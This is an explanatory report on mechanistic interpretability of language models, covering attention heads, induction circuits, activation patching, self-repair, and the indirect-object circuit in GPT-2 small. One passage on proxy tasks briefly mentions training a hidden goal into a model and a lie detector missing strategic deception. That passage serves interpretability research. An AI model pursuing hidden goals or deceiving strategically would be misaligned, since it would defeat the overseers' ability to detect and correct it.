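# Attention-head circuits in large language models and the use of proxy tasks

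## Attention heads, circuits and what "proxy task" means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Engineers can inspect every number inside the network, but this doesn't show them how it produces an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out the steps of a trained model's computation, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Much of the work concerns circuits, which are small groups of components that together produce one behaviour, such as continuing a repeated phrase. Many of the best-understood circuits consist largely of attention heads, the components that move information from one place in the text to another. A large model has thousands of heads, and each can affect all the components in later layers. Nobody has worked out what all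 these connections do, and researchers disagree about what to do instead.

### What an attention head computes

The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token becomes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running sum. Every component "reads" from it by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding the result of another matrix multiplication. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all the layers exchange information through it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a final matrix converts it into one score, called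 a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Two kinds of component, MLP layers and attention heads, write to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers (its neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's size. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard model's parameters. Only attention heads move information between positions, and several run in parallel in each layer.

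Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head has a query matrix $W_Q$, a key matrix $W_K$, a value matrix $W_V$ and an output matrix $W_O$. It first computes a score for each position $j$ up to and including $i$:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j$$

A softmax over $j$ turns these scores into weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to one. The head then adds to the stream at position $i$ the vector

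$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

Ordinary implementations also divide each score by the square root of the query vector's dimension, a constant that Elhage and colleagues leave out. The query-key product $W_Q^{T} W_K$ determines which positions the head reads from, or "attends" to, and the value-output product $W_O W_V$ determines what it copies from them. With the weights $A_{ij}$ held fixed, the rest of the head's computation is linear, so a researcher can study the two products separately.

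The separation also limits what a head can do. If a head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The query-key product can make "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", but what the head copies from there depends on "keep" alone. Elhage and colleagues frequently saw these errors in one-layer models with attention heads but no MLP layers.

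### Two heads together: the induction head

Attention heads can do more when one uses another's output. The standard case is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. After A B … A, it raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where such heads make "sat" more likely as the next word. If each word and the full stop count as one token, the second "cat" is at position 9.

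The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head attends from every position to the position before it and copies that token's identity forward. At position 3, the stream then holds "sat" and, in other dimensions, a record that the preceding token was "cat". The later head is the induction head proper. At position 9, its query encodes the current token, "cat", and its keys encode the copied records, so the score is high wherever the preceding token was "cat", which here is only position 3. Suppose position 3 scores 5 and the other eight positions score 0. The softmax then gives position 3 a weight of $e^5/(e^5+8)$, or about 0.95, and the value-output product copies "sat" from there and raises its logit.

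In symbols, let $e_j$ be the vector of the token at position $j$ and let a superscript 1 mark the earlier head's matrices. The part of the later head's score that does the work is

$$e_i^{T}\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, W_O^{1} W_V^{1}\, e_{j-1},$$

which is large when the token at $i$ is the same as the token at $j-1$. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since the earlier head's output enters through the later head's keys. It could also enter through the queries or the values.

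A single layer cannot do this. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the "sat" at position 3 and the second "cat" have no information in common until a first layer has moved some. They trained a model with two layers, one head in each and no MLP layers, and could read the mechanism from the weights. The first layer's scores favour the previous position, the second layer matches what the first retrieved, and the output matrix produces the token found.

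Elhage and colleagues showed that induction heads work even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where statistics about which word usually follows another don't help. They later corrected a software error in their diagram of connections between heads. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the two-head circuit is a minimal form. For large models, whose weights are much harder to analyse, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token last time and raises that token's logit. Their broader hypothesis is that such heads account for most of a model's ability to predict better as it gets more context. This has strong causal support in small attention-only models and mainly correlational support in large ones.

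### Nodes, edges and circuits

The computational graph of a model shows its components and the routes between them. The nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers, with the token vectors as input and the logits as output. An edge connects two nodes when the output of the first can reach the input of the second directly through the residual stream. Every component's input is a sum of what earlier components wrote, so each head has an edge to every later node, as Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues note in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). The level of detail can vary. Lieberum and colleagues usually treat a head at each token position as a separate node, and an edge leading to a head can also be split into three, for the query, the key and the value.

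A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim carries out one behaviour, with the rest of the model contributing little to it. The induction circuit contains the edge from the token vectors to the previous-token head, the edge from that head to the induction head's keys, the edges that bring the current token to the induction head's query and "sat" to its values, and the edge from the induction head to the logits. Researchers usually evaluate a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated. A faithful circuit need not be the smallest one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, say that researchers typically test only whether the chosen components suffice.

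### Activation patching and ablation

An edge shows that one component can affect another, but finding out whether it does so on a given prompt requires an experiment. The main one is activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another and measures how the answer changes. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the method using two prompts and three runs. The first run uses "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and saves the internal activations. The second uses "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one saved from the first run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

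The result of patching depends on what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate where the model stores the language of the text, but might not affect the components that recall the city. They also prefer to measure the change as a difference between two logits, here those of "Paris" and "Rome", because components add to logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

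Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt. The last method is the same as patching, and is also called resample ablation. Zero has no special meaning inside a model, and values from another prompt tend to keep the network closer to its normal range.

A three-node graph used by Lieberum and colleagues illustrates what such an intervention measures. Node A feeds node B directly and also feeds C, which feeds B. Suppose C = 2A and B = A + 3C. On the first prompt A is 1, so C is 2 and B is 7. On the second prompt all three are 0. Patching A's value from the second prompt into a run of the first lowers C to 0 and B from 7 to 0, so the total effect of A on B is 7. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes only the value passed along the edge from A to B, while C still receives A's original value.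 B then falls from 7 to 6, so the direct effect is 1 and the other 6 is indirect, through C. The size of an effect always depends on the replacement value. If the experimenter had replaced A with its average over the two prompts, 0.5, the total effect would have been 3.5.

In a transformer, patching a single edge is simple because inputs are sums. If $x$ is the input to B, and $A(p)$ and $A(p')$ are A's outputs on the original prompt $p$ and the other prompt $p'$, the experimenter feeds B the vector $x - A(p) + A(p')$ and leaves every other component alone.

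In the induction circuit, a head's direct effect can be much smaller than its total effect. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a two-layer model trained on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the correct continuation is 0. The experimenters removed the first-layer heads' outputs but kept the second layer's attention patterns and value vectors from an unmodified run. Accuracy fell from 99.99% to 99.98%. The first-layer heads therefore have almost no direct effect on the answer, although the second layer needs them to find the right token. Lieberum and colleagues found the same pattern in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, where one head in layer 24 had a large total effect, mostly through later heads.

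A total effect of zero also does not prove that a component plays no role in the behaviour. Its direct and indirect effects may cancel, or another component may make up for its loss. The result can also depend on the direction of the patch. Suppose a component needs the right signal from both of two earlier components to give its normal output. Corrupting either of the two in a normal run breaks the behaviour, but restoring just one of them in a corrupted run changes nothing. If either signal is enough by itself, restoring one repairs the behaviour and corrupting one does no harm. Corrupting a component therefore tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other.

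### Narrow tasks and proxy tasks

All of these experiments need a behaviour with matched prompts and a scorable answer. A narrow task is one short, well-defined behaviour of this kind, usually with a one-token answer, that researchers study as a sample of what the model does. The best-known circuit in the small model GPT-2 performs one such task, choosing the right name at the end of a sentence. Lieberum and colleagues studied another in Chinchilla, outputting the letter (A, B, C or D) that matches the correct answer text. They deliberately left out how the model retrieves the knowledge needed to identify that text.

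*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in late 2025, defines a proxy task as an objective task that gives empirical feedback and tracks progress towards a real goal. The real goal usually concerns future models, which nobody can test yet. In one example, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who do not know the goal try to discover it. A proxy task can mislead if it does not match the real goal closely enough. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark of explicit admissions but miss strategic deception.

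Both of these could loosely be called proxy tasks, since each stands in for something larger. This report uses "narrow task" for one that stands in for the rest of the model's computation. Work on a narrow task succeeds when it yields a correct description of the mechanism, whether or not anyone can use the description. It reserves "proxy task" for a task that stands in for a goal, where success means a good result, even if most of the model remains unexplained. The same behaviour can serve in both roles. For example, Google DeepMind accepts a falsifiable prediction from a hypothesis about a model as a proxy task, so a researcher who describes the induction circuit and then uses that description to predict which prompts will make the circuit fail has set a proxy task.

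When a graph is too large to read, some researchers extract circuits for one narrow task at a time. Others trace features or neurons instead of whole heads. Researchers who still aim for complete understanding look for methods that could eventually cover the entire model. The pragmatic camp, which includes Google DeepMind's team, sets that goal aside and judges its methods by their results on proxy tasks.

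## Why the full computational graph of a large model is hard to read

The computational graph of a small language model has tens of thousands of edges, and that of a large one has tens of millions. Software might be able to analyze much of a graph that size, but the individual nodes are also hard to interpret. A single node may handle many concepts or do different jobs on different texts, and removing it often fails to show what it did.

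### Counting the edges

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP layer. In the first layer, the heads can read only the token vectors. Each head has three inputs (query, key and value), so the 12 heads have 36 incoming edges. The MLP layer has one input, which reads from the token vectors and the 12 heads before it, so it has 13 incoming edges. In the second layer, the heads can read from 14 sources (the token vectors, the 12 earlier heads and the earlier MLP layer), which gives 12 × 3 × 14 = 504 edges into the heads and 26 into the MLP layer. By the twelfth layer, the heads have 144 sources and 5,184 incoming edges. The output reads from all 157 sources.

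For a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, numbering the layers from 0, the total is

$$E = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\Big[\,3H\big(1+(H+1)l\big) + \big(1+(H+1)l+H\big)\Big] + 1 + (H+1)L .$$

The first term in the square brackets counts edges into heads, the second counts edges into the MLP layer, and the terms outside the sum count edges into the output. The table gives the results for GPT-2 small and for a model with the shape of Chinchilla 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads. All these figures are calculated from the models' shapes, not measured.

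| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla 70B's shape |
|---|---|---|
| Edges into heads | 31,320 | 39,452,160 |
| Edges into MLP layers | 1,014 | 210,600 |
| Edges into the output | 157 | 5,201 |
| Total | 32,491 | 39,667,961 |

The larger model has about 36 times as many heads as GPT-2 small but about 1,200 times as many edges, because most edges connect one head to another and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of heads. A person who spent one minute on each edge, eight hours a day, would need 68 days to get through GPT-2 small's graph and about 226 years to get through the larger model's.

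Finding a circuit means choosing which edges of the graph to keep. A graph with $n$ edges has $2^n$ possible subgraphs, so ten edges give 1,024. For GPT-2 small, the number of subgraphs has 9,781 digits. Many of these subgraphs contain no path from the input to the output, but far too many remain to test them all.

These counts treat a head as one node however long the text is. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) instead gives every component a separate node at each token position and adds edges for the information that heads move between positions. On one-sentence prompts, the graph of GPT-2 small had about 593,000 edges on average, 18 times the count above. The graph of Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, had about 25.7 million. If the Chinchilla-shaped graph grew by the same ratio as GPT-2 small's, it would have more than 700 million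 edges. The ratio rises with text length because each head can connect any position to every earlier one.

Researchers could avoid this growth by adding up each edge's importance over all positions, but the smaller graph would leave out distinctions that matter. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another may appear unimportant because the two effects cancel. Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's edges with and without this cancellation, and 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made by the same method on different subsets of the data.

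### Superposition

A complete list of edges would be most useful if each component handled one concept, because a researcher could then give an edge a simple label such as "passes on the subject's name". Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions by overlapping them, which would mean that one component may handle several concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists superposition among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability, though some researchers challenge it.

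A two-dimensional example shows how overlapping could work. The space has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network could give three concepts directions 120 degrees apart. A later component can check for a concept by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that concept's direction. If only the first concept is present, the three results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Neurons that output zero for negative inputs would correctly turn these into 1, 0 and 0. If the first two concepts are present, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the signal is weaker but still correct. If all three are present, the vectors add up to zero and the information is lost, so the scheme works only when few concepts are present at once.

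Spaces with more dimensions have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that the cosine similarity of two random vectors in $d$ dimensions has a mean of 0 and a variance of $1/d$. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so two random directions in it typically overlap by about 1/64. If 40 other concepts were present, each with strength 1 and a random direction, they would disturb the reading of any one concept by about $\sqrt{40/4096}$, or 0.1. The stream could then hold many more than 4,096 concepts, and every vector passing along an edge could be a mixture of several. An experiment showing that an edge matters would therefore not identify which concepts it carries.

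A concept can also be spread over several components. Suppose one head adds the vector $f+g$ to the stream and another adds $f-g$. The $g$ terms cancel, so later components receive $2f$. A researcher who examined either head alone would wrongly conclude that it passes $g$ to later components, and would miss that the two heads work together.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a signal divided between neurons in different layers. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short statements were true or false. In three of the models, a pair of neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. In Gemma-2-9B, one of the pair is in layer 28 and the other in layer 33. A slight disturbance to both neurons changed the later units by more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each alone, because when only one was disturbed,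 the other still supplied part of the signal. Measuring one neuron at a time therefore understates the effect of each.

### Heads that do different jobs on different text

A head's role can depend on the text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much each head directly raised the logit of the correct next token across a million tokens from the training text of the Pythia models, a family of open research models. Large contributions were concentrated on a small share of the tokens. Prompts built for one task may therefore miss most of the cases where a head matters, or show only one of its roles.

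The labels that researchers give to heads can have the same problem. Rushing and Nanda found that some heads that had seemed to be backups in GPT-2 small's name-choosing circuit move names on general text even when nothing is ablated. Ahmad and colleagues describe work in which McDougall and colleagues found that another head in the same model lowers the logit of whichever token the model is about to predict. On a task whose answers are all names, that head would look like a name suppressor, which would be an accurate description for those prompts but too narrow for the model as a whole.

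### Self-repair

Ablation understates a component's importance when later components make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They ran 1,209 factual-recall prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time. They chose whole layers because it was unclear how to group neurons into meaningful units, but acknowledged that layers were probably too coarse.

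For each layer, they compared the direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top-ranked token, averaging the total effect over replacement outputs from 15 other prompts. Ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also remove information that later layers use, so the total effect should be at least as large as the direct one, but for most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller.

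To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured every layer's direct effect again after each ablation. When they ablated the attention heads of layer 18 on one prompt, those of layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less when the layer promoting that token was ablated. These two responses were strongest for ablations at middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly contributed 1 logit would thus appear to contribute only about 0.3 when ablated. An earlier hypothesis was that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, causes this compensation, but this model was trained without it.

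Factual prompts and whole layers are special cases, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on general text in several model families. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was usually incomplete, and its size varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

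Part of the repair happened without any head or neuron changing its output. Before converting the residual stream into logits, the model divides it by a number $S$ proportional to its length, a step called LayerNorm. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and all the remaining contributions grow. If no other component responds, the logit changes by

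$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rescaling by 2% has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimated that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, and they warned against treating the number as precise.

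They traced another part to neurons in the last MLP layer that normally cancel some of a head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a logit and such a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the layer's 11,008 often made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. But the neurons involved changed with the prompt. In a Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most important for repairing a given head on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

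Rushing and Nanda think the search for circuits can still work despite self-repair, because a researcher only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a few components are usually so much more important than the rest that they stand out even after partial repair. This argument is good for circuits with a few dominant components, but weaker for components near the cut-off and for narrow tasks on which the repair happens to be complete. They also caution that some self-repair may be a side effect of ablation, which puts the model into states that no real text would produce.

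Later experiments suggest that compensation is part of ordinary processing. Ahmad and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing ablation with a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ a neuron keeps its normal value, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones, and at −1 it takes the value it would have for the opposite kind of statement. They then measured the contribution $E_r$ that a later unit $r$ made to the verdict, which between −1 and 1 was close to a straight line:

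$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda .$$

If $\text{own}_r$ is 0 and $\gamma_r$ is −2, the unit subtracts 2 from the correct verdict when the model runs normally and contributes nothing at a dose of 0. A researcher using ordinary ablation would measure a rise of 2 and call it repair, although the unit had only stopped opposing a signal that was no longer there. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. This account gives self-repair a single explanation, although Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation unlikely. The evidence covers only one task and units chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so it cannot yet explain the noise that Rushing and Nanda found on general text. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the response here, far below the earlier estimate. Removing a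 head's output shortens the stream, but reversing a signal may not, so the two figures need not conflict.

Cancellation between layers also occurs when nobody intervenes. Patrawala and colleagues compared the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream and found that they point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern appeared in five of seven model families and developed during pretraining. Reversals also became more frequent further into a text, with about one more per token for every 1,000 tokens of context. In these models, an edge from one layer to a much later one can carry content that the next layer has already partly cancelled, so the two layers' edges need to be read together. Much of the circuit research was done on GPT-2, which does not show the pattern found in Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

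Self-repair also makes testing nodes one at a time unreliable. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in the intact model, with the same activations, the same gradients and no effect when ablated alone. The backup's importance appears only once the main component is gone. Their method therefore removes a chosen set of heads, then measures how much each remaining head's importance grows. In GPT-2 small's name-choosing circuit, removing the three main heads lowered the logit gap between the right and wrong names by only 0.28 from 2.57, because backup heads compensated. The method ranked those backups far above most other heads.

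On groups of heads with other roles, its scores agreed with independently measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the agreement was weak, averaging 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Researchers must also supply the set of heads to remove. If they don't know which heads work together, they have to choose among 487,344 possible groups of three in GPT-2 small and about 22 billion in the Chinchilla-shaped model.

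### One output token at a time

All of these self-repair experiments score a single output token. McGrath and colleagues followed the model's top-ranked token, Rushing and Nanda the correct next token, and Ahmad and colleagues a true-or-false verdict. Most circuit methods have the same limit. Ahmad and colleagues say it is an open question how their result carries over to text generation. Yet much of the behaviour researchers now want to explain takes thousands of tokens, since a model may reason in writing before it answers, or call a tool and use the result to choose its next step. Barez and colleagues warn that as models grow, they develop reasoning that researchers cannot yet trace.

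A language model produces its response one token at a time and takes each new token as part of its next input. The probability of a response $y_1,\dots,y_T$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

A circuit for one token explains only how the model predicts that token, given all the earlier text. Suppose a model makes an arithmetic error at token 200 that leads to a wrong answer at token 3,000. A perfectly faithful circuit for the answer might show only that a head copied the earlier number. It would not explain the error, which came from a different circuit at token 200.

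A graph that joined the circuits for all the tokens could be very large. Over 10,000 tokens, each head can connect about 50 million pairs of positions, so the 5,120 heads of the Chinchilla-shaped model can make about 256 billion connections. Some of the graph's links would also lie outside the network, because software picks each token from the model's probabilities, often at random, and a tool's reply may come from a search engine or another program.

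Activation patching becomes harder too, because it relies on comparing the same position in two runs. If a patch changes the token at position 200, the model continues from different text, and a hundred tokens later the two texts may be about different things.

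## Studying one narrow task: the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Many of these obstacles are smaller when researchers study one short behaviour instead of a whole model. The standard example is the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They traced which attention heads in GPT-2 small lead it to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". "John" is the subject of the last clause and "Mary" is its indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

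### The case for narrow tasks

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure behind several circuit studies. Researchers choose a behaviour, write prompts that produce it and pick a metric to measure it. They then decide how finely to divide the model into nodes, and run patching experiments to remove as many nodes and edges as they can. A sharply defined behaviour gives a result that is easier to interpret, because a vaguely defined one would mix several circuits together. Researchers had already explained how some very small models behave on all their training inputs, but Conmy and colleagues considered this intractable for language models.

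The IOI task suits the procedure well. The answer is a single token, so the text cannot drift apart after a patch. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that many circuit researchers use, recommends names of one token each, in the same positions in every prompt, so that saved activations line up. The measure is the logit difference,

$$\text{logit(Mary)} - \text{logit(John)} = \log\frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})} .$$

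To answer correctly, the model must also predict that a person's name comes next, rather than a word like "the" or "her". This computation raises both names' logits, so subtracting one logit from the other largely removes its effect and leaves the choice between the names.

The prompts also come in pairs that differ by one word. Changing "John gave" to "Mary gave" makes "John" the right answer, so patching between the two prompts shows which activations depend on which name was repeated.

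Finally, the task has a simple algorithm that a researcher can guess in advance: output the name that has appeared only once. *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics*, an appeal for more such tasks from the organisation behind the IOI work, asks for behaviours that occur in ordinary training text and follow a simple rule, ideally one that fits in a short Python function. A guess about the algorithm also suggests where to look. The TransformerLens tutorial argues that counting names would be hard for a head at the final "to", because attending 0.3 to each of two "John"s gives the same result as attending 0.6 to one. The repetition should be much easier to detect at the second "John", and another head could then move that information to the final position.

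Wang and colleagues compare their approach to the use of model organisms in biology, where detailed study of one species leads to discoveries about many. But their companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, calls the work "streetlight interpretability" because they picked a task they expected to be able to explain. Tasks with discrete steps are more likely to have a single compact circuit. The researchers suspect that most language-model behaviours instead come from large numbers of correlations spread over many components, so success on this task is weak evidence that other behaviours will be as easy to explain.

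### Path patching and the search from the output

Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates and 100 first names. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, or a probability ratio of about 35 to 1. For comparison, they put three unrelated names into the same templates, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name repeats in these prompts, so they have no single right answer.

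To find out which heads influence which, they introduced path patching. Ordinary activation patching measures a head's total effect, whereas path patching isolates its effect on a chosen receiver, which can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of later heads. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the comparison prompt, and save all the activations.
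2. Run the original prompt again with the head's output taken from the comparison prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, let the MLP layers recompute, and record what the receiver would now get as input.
3. Run the original prompt once more with only that recorded input inserted at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute normally. The change in the logit difference measures how much the route matters.

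Since the MLP layers recompute in step 2, a "direct" effect here can pass through MLP layers but not through other heads. *The Same But Different* (2024) describes path patching as the field's most widely accepted technique, but notes that it only identifies important heads. To learn what a head does, Wang and colleagues also examined where it attends and what it writes.

The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. In their notation, 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both counts starting at zero. Patching the paths from each head to the logits showed that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 contributed most to the right answer, while 10.7 and 11.10 worked against it. They then found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect the queries of the three helpful ones. The values of those four depended on heads that act at the second "John", and the keys of some of these depended on heads 2.2 and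 4.11.

### What the 26 heads do

The table lists the seven classes in the order in which they act, apart from the last two.

| Class | Heads | Position where they act | Where they mainly attend | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | A record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | A signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
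| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | The same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | A signal that steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | A replacement for ablated name movers |

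After "John went … John", an induction head normally raises the logit of "went". In this circuit, later heads instead use its output as a pointer to the first "John" and as a sign that the name has occurred before.

The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject) bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it enters the name movers' queries. The name movers then give the indirect object an average of 0.59 of their attention and copy it. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of individual names through each head's value-output matrix and converted the results to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

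An S-inhibition head could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John" or to avoid the place where "John" first stood. To separate these two signals, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the same subject but swaps the positions of the names in the first clause. Patching from prompts altered in this way reduced the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. Their results roughly fit

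$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}} ,$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, −1 when the two names trade roles and 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself. It comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the position signal in their outputs produced at least 88% of the drop that resulted from altering it in the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the repeated name had almost no effect. The name must reach the S-inhibition heads some other way, perhaps straight from the second "John".

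Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers make the model less confident, which would reduce the penalty in training when it is wrong. They found the backup heads by accident. When they ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. This was one of the first clear cases of self-repair. A new round of path patching revealed heads that had compensated for the loss, and the researchers kept eight whose effect exceeded an arbitrary threshold of 2%. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers in the intact model. Which heads count as part of the circuit therefore depends partly on the researchers' choices, and the conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* counts 28 heads instead of 26.

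### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of a circuit. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when only the circuit's heads work normally. To compute $F(C)$, they replace the output of every other head with its average over comparison prompts from the same template.

The effect of ablating a head depends on which prompts are used to compute the average. When the researchers first averaged over IOI prompts, ablating the duplicate-token and induction heads had little effect. That average still contained the information that a name was repeated, though not which one. They switched to prompts with three different names to remove that information too.

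**Faithfulness** is measured here by this difference, which should be small:

$$|F(M)-F(C)| .$$

The result was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. This measure compares two averages, so errors on individual prompts can cancel. If the model scored 3.5 on every prompt and a circuit scored 6 on half of them and 1 on the rest, the circuit would get a perfect result. According to a comment on the companion post, one of the paper's peer reviewers objected to using averages for this reason.

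A simpler circuit with 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers and a few others, had a faithfulness score of 0.1, which means it matched the full model more closely than the complete circuit did. Choosing a circuit by faithfulness alone would therefore have meant choosing the less complete explanation.

**Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, this difference should be small:

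$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)| ,$$

where $C\setminus K$ is the circuit without $K$. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms and either is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them is faithful, but removing that mechanism from both the circuit and the model destroys the circuit's performance and leaves the model's intact.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads gave small differences for the full circuit and much larger ones for the 13-head circuit. They then searched for the most damaging sets by repeatedly drawing ten heads at random and removing the one that increased the difference most. This search produced differences as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit does not include.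 One of the sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and they could not say what such mixtures had in common.

**Minimality** requires every head $v$ in the circuit to matter. For each one, there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which this difference is large:

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)| .$$

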